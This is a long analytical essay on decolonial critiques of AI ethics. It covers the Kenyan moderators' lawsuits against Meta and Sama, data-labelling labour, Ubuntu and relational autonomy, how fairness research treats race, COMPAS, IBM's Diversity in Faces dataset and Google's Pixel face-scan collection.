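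The psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya examined 140 of the moderators who sued. According to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*, he found that many still had signs of post-traumatic stress disorder and major depression about a year after they stopped moderating. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reported in September 2026 that at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication. People who join a lawsuit may be sicker than colleagues who do not, so these findings can't establish how common such illness is among moderators in general. Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor Meta used after Sama, deny the claims and say professionals looked after the moderators' mental health.

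Moderators tried to organise from the start. Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in trying to form a union, according to a TIME report excerpted by MediaWell. In January 2023 Sama announced that it was leaving content moderation, and about 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs as a result. Some of them say that they were let go for trying to unionise and that Majorel then refused to hire them. That May, more than 150 moderators who had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, founded what Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes as Africa's first content moderators' union.

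### What the courts have decided

Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. Other moderators followed in March 2023, in a group that now numbers more than 180. They accuse the companies of forced labour, human trafficking and unlawful dismissal, among other things. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it was not based in Kenya and had not employed the moderators.

Kenyan judges have repeatedly rejected this defence. The media scholar Toussaint Nothias, of New York University, explains that a judge kept Meta in Motaung's case in February 2023 partly because the company offers its services and sells advertising in Kenya. In an interim ruling in June 2023, another judge, Byram Ongaya, called Facebook the moderators' "true employer", in part because they worked on Facebook's own software. Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the moderators' case, welcomed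 the ruling as probably the first of its kind anywhere in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023). Mediation failed later that year. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to go ahead.

These decisions matter because outsourcing is supposed to separate the company that benefits from the company that is liable, but they don't establish that anyone broke the law. In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta executive and several people who had given evidence for Sama to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Motaung had sued four years earlier, and his lawyers celebrated the chance to present their case. The court had not yet set a date for the next hearing.

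By then Sama was in a new dispute. It had given up moderation but still labelled data for Meta's AI, including video from the company's Ray-Ban smart glasses. In February 2026 workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had seen footage of people using the toilet and having sex. Less than two months later Meta ended the contract, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Meta said it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards, Sama said it had always met them, and a Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that Meta was punishing the staff for speaking out. Meta has not addressed the allegation, which the timing makes plausible but doesn't prove.

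In August 2026, Muthoni reports, 30 former workers sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million. They want the court to strike down the non-disclosure agreement they had to sign. Their evidence includes a message from March telling staff not to talk to journalists, and an exit form that forbids them to discuss the work for five years. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this work confidential, since the videos show people's private lives. But Sama was selling itself as an ethical employer, and TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* notes that it advertised living wages, medical cover and mental health support. Outsiders can't check such claims if workers aren't allowed to discuss their jobs.

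### Freelancers in Bangladesh

Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, studied people in Bangladesh who find work through platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr and, unlike Sama's workers, have no employer they could sue. In eight months of fieldwork between May 2024 and August 2025, they interviewed 34 people, 28 of them men, and watched about 60 hours of classes at training centres in Dhaka and Jashore.

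Many workers saw platform work as a prestigious technology job. They learned it by renting computers in cyber cafés, copying the advertisements of successful freelancers and asking for help in WhatsApp groups. They reported low and unreliable pay, and algorithms that made them less visible to clients if they took a break or received a bad rating. Clients forbade them to show finished work in their portfolios and sometimes threatened legal action if they claimed credit for it. Some workers posed as Americans, using borrowed identity documents and software that disguised their location, and if this won them jobs, a lack of skill was not what had held them back.

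Only 15 of the 34 participants had done data annotation, and almost as many had worked as graphic designers or web developers. The researchers also required at least six months' experience, which excluded anyone who had given up sooner. Their study is better evidence of how people survive in this market than of what AI data work typically pays. It does show that the invisibility Muldoon and Wu describe harms freelancers in practice, because those who can't show past work have more trouble finding the next job.

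### Better than the alternatives?

Jantina de Vries, a bioethicist at the University of Cape Town, thinks people often oversimplify the story of Kenya's data workers. She sees their jobs as neither pure exploitation nor pure benevolence. In *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (Times Higher Education, 2026), she says the workers need protection, psychological support and stable employment, but also that the jobs often bring income and opportunity where there are few alternatives.

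The workers' own statements support her. The labellers on the OpenAI project did not want to lose it. The moderators who sued Meta said they came from poor backgrounds and needed the money, and The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reports that they also believed in the work, which kept violent material away from children and spared families from seeing relatives' bodies online. Many Kenyans work informally, often for less than the legal minimum wage, so even a wage close to that minimum can be an improvement.

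This is a good answer to anyone who wants the jobs to disappear, but a much weaker one to the moderators, who are asking for better pay and care and for the freedom to organise. The lack of other work makes the jobs valuable, and it also allows an employer to impose worse terms than it could easily afford to offer. An employer that does this exploits its workers, even if they gain from the job.

OpenAI could have afforded to pay more for the labelling it bought from Sama. By a rough estimate that ignores tax, doubling a junior labeller's take-home pay would have added about $1.32, or 11 per cent, to the hourly fee of $12.50. OpenAI put the value of the whole partnership at about $150,000, so the extra cost would have been around $16,000. Within a year of the project's end, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion with investors. Sama was in a harder position, because a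 supplier that raises its prices alone may lose the contract to a cheaper rival.

That is an argument for rules that bind every supplier. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged*, reports that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, called in November 2026 for tighter regulation of outsourcing and compensation for the workers. But Kenya has Sama's problem on a larger scale, since clients can also leave the country. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that a government eager for outsourcing jobs has in effect taken Meta's side. The dispute had reached the president, according to Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*. Colonial history may partly explain why Kenya needs these jobs so badly, but Kenyan politicians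 are now choosing how to compete for them, and Kenyan judges have so far made that choice harder.

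## Ethics principles presented as universal

Decolonial critics also object to the content of AI ethics. Most published frameworks list fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy as universal values. Critics argue that people from a small part of the world wrote these lists and built their own idea of what a person is into them.

*AI ethics through a decolonial lens* (Nemorin and Bonami, 2026) points out that when Anna Jobin and two colleagues surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019, they found that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented. The African Union has since adopted its own AI strategy. The guidelines also favored some values over others, with 73 mentioning transparency and only six mentioning solidarity. But a value can come from one place and still be good for people elsewhere. A farmer in Zambia whose bank refuses him a loan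 may want an explanation as much as a farmer in France would. Critics therefore have to show both where the principles came from and that something in them fails people outside the West.

### Ethics as a colonial rationality

Rachel Adams makes the most sweeping version of the charge. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Decolonized?* she treats ethics as a "colonial rationality", a way of reasoning that helped justify and sustain colonial rule. Colonial governments usually claimed to be doing good. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa and also promised to improve the "moral and material well-being" of its people. No Africans took part, so Europeans decided what counted as well-being, and the promise made the conquest look respectable to other Europeans.

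In a talk in March 2022, Adams described three "conceits" of AI ethics today: companies try out risky technology in formerly colonised countries, evade ethical standards in places such as Myanmar, Nigeria and Palestine, and use data from formerly colonised populations to make products more ethical for Western customers.

Taking people's data can satisfy a fairness principle. Facial recognition has often made more mistakes on darker skin, and one remedy is to collect more images of dark-skinned faces. In 2018 Zimbabwe's government agreed to work with CloudWalk, a Chinese company that reportedly expected to use Zimbabwean faces to improve its software in this way. This would make the software fairer by the usual measure, but the Zimbabweans in the dataset would gain little, and their government would be better able to recognise them. Because CloudWalk isn't Western, the incentive probably comes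 as much from the market for accurate software as from European ethics.

Adams's history gives people in former colonies a reason to be suspicious of principles presented as universal, but it can't settle whether those principles are sound. Enslaved and colonised people used ethical arguments too. Ottobah Cugoano, whom slave traders had kidnapped as a child in what is now Ghana, published a book in London in 1787 that condemned slavery on Christian grounds and as a violation of natural liberty. If past misuse discredited a moral tradition, it would discredit Cugoano's argument too. Nemorin and Bonami, who cite Adams, call ethics itself "a Western construct". That can't be right, because they also want AI ethics to learn from non-Western moral traditions.

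The Berlin promise failed Africans mainly because they had no way to enforce it. Better wording would not have helped them.

### What a bias test leaves out

Paola Ricaurte Quijano, of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, focuses more on what AI ethics overlooks than on where it came from. She made her argument in *AI Ethics for the majority world*, a 2023 talk based on an earlier article. ("Majority world" is her preferred term for the Global South.) She describes three processes that work together. Datafication turns people's lives into data, algorithms use the data to classify people, and automation acts on the classifications. She argues that together these processes rank people and regions globally and so deepen inequalities of wealth, knowledge and environmental harm. She calls this violence, and thinks discussions of AI ethics miss most of it because they concentrate on bias.

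Immigration control illustrates her argument well. In an essay for the online publication Bot Populi, she says that the US Department of Homeland Security relies heavily on surveillance technology and predictive analytics to control immigrants. An auditor could test such a system for bias, find that it makes no more mistakes about Hondurans than about Canadians, and pass it without asking whether the department should hold the data, whether "risk" is a reasonable way to classify a migrant, or what happens to a family after the software flags one of its members.

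Ricaurte Quijano's idea of violence also includes harm to land, from the mines that supply AI's hardware to the dumps in poorer countries where much of the discarded equipment ends up. She showed her audience a picture of people in Chile protesting against a planned data centre. As an alternative she offers "tequiologies", an idea from Yásnaya Aguilar, a Mixe linguist and activist from Mexico. *Tequio* is the practice of working together on a common task, such as building a school, and a tequiology would be a technology that a community makes and shares in this way.

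Using the word "violence" so broadly weakens the argument. Ricaurte Quijano says that these processes are causing physical deaths, but in the talk she doesn't trace any death to a particular system. The word also covers both polluted water and biased scores, which need different remedies. Some frameworks already address more than bias. In the Bot Populi essay, she criticises technology companies for offering narrow technical fixes, often as part of ethics-washing, but she considers UNESCO's Recommendation more comprehensive because it covers AI from design to disposal. She doubts that even a good framework will change much while a few companies and countries have the power to ignore it.

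### Autonomy and Ubuntu

In their 2023 paper *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi and the philosopher Simona Tiribelli focus their critique on one principle, autonomy.

AI ethics usually understands autonomy as a person's ability to weigh the costs and benefits of the available actions and decide for herself, an idea some decolonial critics trace to the European Enlightenment. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines, for example, say that people who interact with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". Companies typically try to honour the principle through consent forms, explanations and ways to opt out.

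AI can violate autonomy even in this sense. As Nemorin and Bonami summarise the argument, platforms use patterns in data to determine in advance what people can see and how they can interact. This weakens people's ability to reason about their choices and undermines their rights to opinion, information and privacy. Mhlambi and Tiribelli therefore accept protecting individual choice, but they argue that even when this protection works, it doesn't produce fair outcomes for the people AI harms most.

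Even if everyone who uses a lending app reads the terms and freely agrees to them, the app may still learn from their records to refuse loans to their neighbours, who agreed to nothing. If the neighbourhood is poor because a colonial government once barred its residents from owning land, the refusals will prolong that disadvantage, and reviewers who check only for valid consent will find nothing wrong.

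Mhlambi and Tiribelli propose relational autonomy as a remedy, drawing on moral philosophy and on Ubuntu, a southern African tradition of thought often summed up in the saying "a person is a person through other persons". In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Mhlambi had already used Ubuntu to argue that automated decisions do harm by violating this relational personhood.

"Relational" has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, other people affect how well someone can run her own life. Teachers may widen her choices, for example, and a tyrannical employer may narrow them. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (2026) defines relational autonomy in roughly this way, and a liberal can fully accept the weak reading. On the strong reading, relationships are part of what makes her a person, so a system that damages them wrongs her even if it leaves her options untouched.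 The Ubuntu saying suggests the strong reading, and Mhlambi's earlier argument seems to depend on it.

The difference could matter to a hospital that buys software to predict which patients are at risk. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article about medical AI in Africa, describes a hypothetical tool that correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends a well-tested treatment, but doesn't account for her family obligations, her religion or her ability to keep up the treatment. The tool could easily satisfy a reviewer who cares about individual autonomy and asks whether she understands the recommendation and can refuse it. A reviewer guided by Ubuntu would also ask whether the tool supports understanding and shared responsibility among the people involved in her care.

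The hospital would have to change its procedures to act on the second review. It could let a nurse record that the patient looks after three children and lives four hours away, and let the doctor adjust the treatment. It could judge the software partly by how many patients complete their treatment. Since the software learns from many people's records, the hospital could also let patients vote as a group on whether to use it.

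Good doctors already ask about patients' families, and a defender of the usual principles could accept most of these changes as better medicine. The two approaches conflict more sharply when the patient and her relatives disagree. If a woman wants contraception and her husband's family objects, a strict rule of individual confidentiality protects her, while a relational rule might expose her unless it specifies which relationships deserve support. Many feminist philosophers who write about relational autonomy would agree, since they developed the idea partly to explain how oppressive relationships limit people. But a hospital would still need the confidentiality rule, so relational autonomy works better as an addition to individual rights than as a replacement.

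Mhlambi and Tiribelli may also overstate how central autonomy is, since only 34 of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey mentioned freedom or autonomy. But their argument extends to other principles. In *Inequalities and artificial intelligence*, Tiribelli applies it to fairness and warns that thinly defined principles are easy to use for ethics-washing.

### African data ethics and local meanings

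Researchers can begin with what Africans have written about data ethics instead of revising one Western principle. *African Data Ethics* (Barrett, Okolo and colleagues, 2025) draws six major and 19 minor principles from 50 documents across several disciplines. The major principles are to challenge unequal power, assert self-determination over data, invest in local data institutions and infrastructure, use communal practices, put marginalised communities at the centre, and uphold the common good.

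These principles require more than the usual lists do. Investing in local institutions means spending money in the country the data came from, while a company can test a model for bias without giving that country anything. The framework gives less guidance on who must pay. It also reflects the views of people who write about data ethics, whose priorities may differ from those of a market trader in Lagos or a herder in Niger.

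Barrett and colleagues then compared their framework with seven others, each written for a particular group or region. They found that the frameworks included similar values but interpreted them differently. The overlap counts against the view that African ethics and the other traditions have little in common. The differences support a more modest criticism, that agreement on a word such as "fairness" can hide disagreement about what it requires.

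Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of disagreement in *Lost in Translation*. They approached 62 experts who worked on AI and knew a particular culture well, and interviewed 14 of them, in ten countries including Ghana, Bangladesh, Jamaica and New Zealand. They asked each participant to define five common terms (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) "based on your cultural context".

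Participants kept the values but gave them other meanings. They described privacy as something families and communities negotiate together. For them, fairness began with access. One said that "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". Transparency meant being able to question a decision and trust whoever made it. One participant described farmers who asked how an AI tool predicted rain. Nobody could explain, and the farmers became uncomfortable about sharing their data. A participant from Ghana complained that foreign platforms imposed their own rules on nudity, although Ghana's norms and laws were different.

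Oguine and colleagues call these differences "translation gaps". Their study is too small to show how common such gaps are, as they acknowledge. Asking participants to define privacy according to their culture also makes the gaps look larger, because it prompts them to talk about their culture. The study had one participant from France and one from the United States, so it can't show that Westerners would answer differently, and plenty of French families presumably keep secrets together too. The paper's main quotation about Māori privacy is also questionable, because it is attributed to a participant listed as an academic in Bangladesh. The examples are more convincing than the general theory, because a company can look up Ghana's law on nudity or find out whether farmers understand a forecast.

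### Human rights and local values

A defender of universal principles can point out that colonised people used them against their rulers. Critics of empire often applied these principles more consistently than the imperial powers did. In the Atlantic Charter of 1941, Britain and the United States declared their respect for every people's right to choose its own government. Winston Churchill then told Parliament that this referred mainly to European countries under Nazi rule. The African National Congress nevertheless applied the Charter to Africa point by point in *Africans' Claims in South Africa* (1943), and added a bill of rights. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that foreign domination of a people denied fundamental human rights.

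The historian Samuel Moyn has argued that anticolonial movements mostly wanted self-government and cared less about individual rights. But they claimed self-government as a principle for every people. Decolonial writers on AI also rely on universal claims. Mhlambi helped draft the Decolonial AI Manyfesto, which, according to Stanford HAI, calls for historically marginalised groups to "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures". Presumably this is meant to apply in every culture, including those whose leaders disagree.

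In the 1970s Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo), banned Christian names and European suits in the name of African authenticity, while he ran a one-party state and enriched himself. Barrett and colleagues note that officials have used cultural nationalism to suppress dissent. An AI company would face the same problem if a government asked it to identify gay users and dismissed privacy as a Western idea. If the company deferred to local values, it would be deferring to whoever had the power to define them.

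Critics of Western frameworks need not accept that result, because African states have already written a rights treaty that includes communal values. The 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights protects individuals, gives them duties towards their families and communities, and grants whole peoples a right to their natural wealth. In 2001 the African commission that oversees the treaty found that Nigeria had violated the rights of the Ogoni people, whose land had been polluted by oil extraction. But the commission could only make recommendations, and the government took more than a decade to launch a cleanup.

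### Borrowing a word without its obligations

If a treaty can combine individual rights with communal duties, a company might try to answer its critics by adding Ubuntu to its list of principles. Adams feared that decoloniality would be absorbed in this way and become "another rationality that justifies and legitimates AI", as *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives* quotes her.

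Afrika Techno Policy's blog post *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) finds a similar weakness in academic writing. According to the post, many papers describe a problem such as bias or data colonialism and then introduce Ubuntu as an alternative to Western individualism. They say it stands for care, solidarity and harmony but don't explain what an institution should do differently. The post doesn't count these papers, so its claim that there are many rests on its author's reading.

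Ubuntu may also be the wrong word for much of Africa, since it comes from the Nguni languages of southern Africa. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, observes that nearly everyone who proposes it for AI assumes it is pan-African and clear enough to serve as a framework, and he questions both assumptions. A company that adopts Ubuntu on behalf of more than fifty countries again presents one tradition's values as everyone's, which is the mistake it is trying to correct.

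Some writers develop the idea further. Afrika Techno Policy gives the example of consent. Data about one person often reveals something about her relatives or neighbours, so her consent alone can't justify its use, and some authors propose a data commons governed collectively. The post also praises a 2025 paper by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who use African feminist ethics to criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu. They point to women farmers and carers whom mines and electronic waste sites have harmed or displaced. A call for communal harmony would be of little use to these women if it discouraged them from complaining. But the post finds that even this paper gives little detail on how its values would change governance in practice.

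South African judges have had to decide what ubuntu requires. In 1995 the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty, and several judges relied on ubuntu alongside the constitutional rights to life and dignity. The state argued mainly that executions deterred violent crime. The court assumed that most South Africans favoured the death penalty, but held that public opinion could not decide the case. The next year the court upheld an amnesty that prevented victims of apartheid from suing the people who had tortured them or killed their relatives. It relied partly on a passage in the interim constitution that called for ubuntu and reconciliation. The amnesty may have been necessary for peace, but many victims lost their claims and received little in return.

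An AI company that invokes Ubuntu could likewise use it to limit its own conduct or to ask the people it has harmed for patience. In an interview excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi said that Ubuntu's commitment to equity will often make building AI slow, because a process that seeks fairness and consensus is "always going to be slow". Outsiders can therefore check how a company uses Ubuntu by asking which product it delayed until the people affected had agreed to it, and what it would have done if they had refused.

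## Race named but not analysed

Mollema's warning about name-dropping is easier to check in research papers than in company statements, because researchers publish their work and others can count what is in it. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane et al., 2022) came closest to such a check. It analysed 526 of the 535 papers published between 2018 and 2021 at the field's two leading conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society).

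### Rating 526 papers

Birhane and colleagues rated the papers on three scales. The concreteness scale separates papers about an existing technology or particular people from abstract ones, which rely on thought experiments, universal principles or mathematics. The disparity scale measures how far a paper deals with AI's unequal effects on different groups. A "strong" paper makes those effects its main subject, a "medium" paper discusses them substantially, and a "weak" paper mentions them, perhaps only in passing. An "agnostic" paper does not discuss AI's effects on people, and they called a paper "inadequate" if they thought it naive or hostile to equality. For strong, medium and weak papers, the explicitness scale records whether the paper names the people affected.

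Two people independently rated 91 per cent of the papers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.91 and 0.93 on all three scales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This means the raters applied the definitions consistently, but not necessarily that the definitions are good.

About half the papers were concrete. On disparity, 40 per cent were agnostic, 31 per cent weak and 17 per cent medium, and only 47 papers, or 9 per cent, were strong. The papers that mentioned unequal effects divide as follows:

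| Disparity rating | Papers | Papers that named an affected group |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 47 | 42 |
| Medium | 88 | 67 |
| Weak | 164 | 60 |
| Total | 299 | 169 |

Of the 169 papers that named an affected group, 60 (36 per cent) said little about how AI affected it. This is the survey's closest measure of naming without analysis. But 64 per cent of the papers that named a group were medium or strong, compared with 20 per cent of those that discussed unequal effects without naming one.

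Authors named race more often than any other category, in 102 papers, compared with 89 for gender and 14 for age. Birhane and colleagues don't say how many of the 102 were weak. Their totals are consistent with any number from none to 60, so the 36 per cent can't be taken as a figure for race. The tally also doesn't distinguish authors who warn that a system may discriminate by race, without saying against whom, from those who studied a specific group, such as Black women applying for mortgages.

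The ratings have other weaknesses. The raters read only each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion, so they could have marked down a paper that analysed race carefully in its middle sections. Some agnostic papers may have had another subject, such as how to explain a model's output. The "inadequate" label is the most open to dispute. One paper that received it described a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office to predict who was likely to be arrested again, so that the office could offer them social services. Birhane and colleagues thought that predictive work inside a racist justice system "risks becoming anti-Black" if it doesn't examine that racism. Someone who cared more about whether people got the services might have rated the paper differently.

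The survey also stops in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the papers were already changing. Between 2018 and 2021, medium and strong papers rose from 12 to 37 per cent of the total, while agnostic papers fell from 61 to 29 per cent. Much of the change came from AIES, where the agnostic share halved.

### Which races, and who chose them

For *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) read 60 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2020 that dealt with fairness and mentioned race, and recorded how each one defined race.

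Twenty-four of the 60 papers used no racial categories. Some gave race as an example and never returned to it. Others discussed it only as a concept, so the 24 may include some of the most thoughtful papers as well as the emptiest. Another 12 left the categories for whoever applied the algorithm to choose. The remaining 24 used 14 schemes between them, most often a division into Black and white. Only three of these 24 disclosed how they had classified people of mixed race, and only nine gave a reason for their choice of scheme.

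The reasons were often practical. A city office had already recorded race in a certain way, an algorithm could handle only two groups, or a group was too small for reliable statistics. These are reasonable grounds, but the choice of categories can change the result. Suppose a system misjudges 5 per cent of Asian applicants and 20 per cent of Black applicants. A researcher who combines equal numbers of both as "non-white" will report an error rate of 12.5 per cent, and readers will not learn that the rate for Black applicants is 20 per cent.

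Alex Hanna and three colleagues had already argued in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) that fairness researchers tend to treat race as a single variable with a handful of values and the groups as interchangeable, which leaves out what is particular to each group's oppression. Abdu and colleagues quote an extreme case, a 2018 paper by Cynthia Dwork and others who had no data on sensitive traits such as race and used "the first binary feature" in their dataset instead. This is harmless for testing whether an algorithm works, but it shows that the method needed two groups and that it didn't matter who was in them.

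This is a serious omission for anyone who accepts Quijano's account. If colonisers created racial categories to decide who would do which work, then a researcher who takes those categories from a spreadsheet adopts part of that system without asking what it was for. Abdu and colleagues make the milder claim that choosing categories is a political decision, and that the field's habits let researchers make it without making it visible.

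### The COMPAS data

Birhane and colleagues also examined how researchers used one famous case, ProPublica's 2016 investigation of the risk-scoring software COMPAS. Reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what happened to them over the next two years. Among those who were not charged with a new crime, COMPAS had rated nearly half the Black defendants as medium or high risk, but under a quarter of the white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Mathematicians and computer scientists soon proved that both sides could be right, because an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards of fairness when two groups have different rates of recorded reoffending.

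ProPublica published its data, and fairness researchers began testing their methods on it. According to Birhane and colleagues, many of these researchers mentioned the investigation briefly in their papers and then looked for ways to make the predictions fairer. They didn't ask how the police and courts had produced the data, or whether better predictions would help the people being scored.

In criminal justice data, "reoffending" means that the authorities recorded a new offence. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will record more offences there for the same behaviour. A risk score could then predict the records perfectly and still exaggerate the difference in behaviour between Black and white defendants. A researcher who balances the score's error rates between the two groups uses race in the calculations but does not correct for the difference in policing.

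Birhane and colleagues take as an example a 2021 paper in which Bahar Taskesen and others proposed a statistical test of fairness and tried it on the COMPAS data. Taskesen and colleagues warn that "vicious" inspectors might misuse such a test. Birhane and colleagues object that this blames bad individuals, when a conscientious inspector in a racist system could do the same damage through routine work. They give more credit to Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, who investigated racial bias in the arrest records, and to a team led by P. M. Krafft, who worked with community organisers to design a toolkit for auditing AI.

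This part of their argument rests on a reading of selected papers. They call "many" of them shallow but give no number. Abstract work on COMPAS was also more useful than they suggest, because the proof that two kinds of fairness conflict shows that a court must choose between them. Alexandra Chouldechova published one version of that proof in 2017 and was later one of Fogliato's co-authors, so the same researcher can do the mathematics and pay attention to policing.

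Part of the disagreement is about prisons, and analysis in a fairness paper can't resolve it. Birhane and colleagues think that repeated efforts to improve risk scores help maintain a punitive system. McFadden and Alvarez (2024), in *Performative Ethics From Within the Ivory Tower*, go further and call for the abolition of oppressive systems, which they contrast with reforms that leave the world as it is. They also warn that naming racism in a paper "does not automatically denote critical engagement". But a defendant jailed because of an inflated score has good reason to want a more accurate one now. Better scores could prolong mass imprisonment, but that claim needs evidence about how courts use them.

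### IBM's Diversity in Faces

A shallow treatment of race in a fairness paper mostly leaves the reader without an explanation. But a company that treats racial bias as a shortage of data has a reason to collect more, which may harm other people.

Face datasets did have a shortage of darker-skinned people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified people's sex from photographs. IBM's system misclassified about 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men. In January 2019 IBM released *Diversity in Faces*, a dataset with measurements of nearly a million faces, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) began the introduction to the paper of the same name by asking readers, "Have you ever been treated unfairly?" They pointed out that in six of eight well-known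 face datasets more than 80 per cent of the faces were lighter-skinned.

The photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose owner had released a collection of 100 million images for research. Merler and colleagues kept a picture if it had a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people reuse it, and if it showed a sufficiently large, clear face looking roughly at the camera. They did not select for skin colour or any other facial trait. They acknowledged that the dataset was not completely balanced, because Flickr's users were not a balanced sample of humanity. It was a dataset about diversity because software and human annotators recorded 47 features of each face, including skin colour, symmetry and estimated age, so that researchers could work out how varied a collection was. Measuring variety is a reasonable scientific aim, but it didn't make this collection representative.

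One of the facial measurements in "Diversity in Faces", by Merler and colleagues, is the nasal index, the width of the nose divided by its height. In British India around 1900, the colonial official Herbert Risley used the same ratio to argue that castes were races and could be ranked by it. Merler and colleagues took it from a study of how young people's faces change with age, and it has other innocent uses. Still, "Diversity in Faces" discusses race, ethnicity and fairness at some length without mentioning that colonial governments had measured faces.

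The photographer grants a Creative Commons licence, so the licence doesn't show whether the person in the picture agreed. Olivia Solon of NBC News obtained the dataset from a source and contacted some of the photographers. One of them, Greg Peverill-Conti, had more than 700 pictures in it and told her, "None of the people I photographed had any idea". IBM said that it took privacy seriously, gave the data only to verified researchers and let people opt out. But Solon reported in *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'* that opting out was almost impossible, because photographers had to send IBM links to the pictures and IBM had not published a list of the pictures it was using.

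IBM told reporters that the project was for research, not commercial purposes, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). The dataset contained no names, so nobody could identify a person from it alone. But IBM also had a surveillance business. Solon reports that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 IBM sold New York's police a system for searching camera footage by skin tone, and that it had released software that tagged people in body-camera video as Asian, Black or white. IBM replied that such systems were not inherently discriminatory and that it would not take part in racial profiling. It would not disclose what data it had used to train its commercial face recognition.

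In 2020, people in Illinois whose photographs were in the dataset sued IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a smaller firm, FaceFirst, under a state law that requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as face geometry. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains that the cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement. Microsoft and Amazon won in October 2022 because of where the conduct took place, so the judge did not decide whether anyone should have asked the people in the photographs. Google won on similar grounds in 2024, faced an amended complaint and settled in October 2025 on terms that Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* describes as unspecified.

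Microsoft and Amazon downloaded the dataset to see whether it would help their products recognise a wider range of faces. According to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022), court documents show that neither company decided to use it. The people in the photographs therefore lost some privacy, but the dataset did not make either company's products fairer.

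### Five dollars for a face

In 2019, Google wanted scans of many kinds of faces for the Pixel 4, a phone that its owner could unlock by looking at it. It hired contractors through the staffing firm Randstad to collect them. That October, the New York *Daily News* published accounts from several of the contractors, who said they had orders to find people with darker skin and offer each a $5 gift card for a scan.

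Contractors said they had approached students, as well as homeless Black people in Atlanta. One former contractor said homeless people were "the least likely to say anything to the media". Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019) also repeats claims that workers called the scan a "selfie game" or a survey and pressed people to sign a consent form without reading it. Most of this comes from unnamed sources, but the newspaper later published a photograph of homeless people queuing for the cards in an Atlanta park, and a city worker had also seen the queue.

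It is less clear who gave the orders. Some contractors blamed Google managers for the instruction to find darker-skinned people. According to The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People*, the source who described the order to focus on Black homeless people said no Google manager was present when it was given. Google confirmed it had hired Randstad's contractors but would not confirm individual allegations. The Verge (2019) reported that Google suspended the programme and opened an investigation. In an email answering the city's questions, Google executives said their goal was "a fair and secure feature that works across different skin tones and face shapes".

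Making the phone work well for people with dark skin was a good goal. A phone that struggles with dark skin is a worse product for millions of people and may be easier for a stranger to unlock, though few of the people in that Atlanta park were likely to buy one that cost $799. Recruiting darker-skinned volunteers is an obvious way to fix the problem. The contractors could have done so honestly by explaining what the scan was for, giving people time to read the form and paying a sum that someone with a home and a job would also have accepted. Getting a signature by calling the scan a game doesn't secure meaningful consent, even if the finished phone is fair.

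### Who gains from better recognition

Whether representative data helps the people it represents depends partly on who will use the system. The owner of a phone gains directly when it recognises her. A person in a police photograph may also gain, because errors can lead to wrongful arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that face recognition makes more mistakes about Black people, women, East Asians and older people. But the person in the photograph may also lose if police trust the improved system and so use it more often in her neighbourhood. The law professor Woody Hartzog told Solon that face recognition can do great harm when it makes mistakes and can become more oppressive as it improves.

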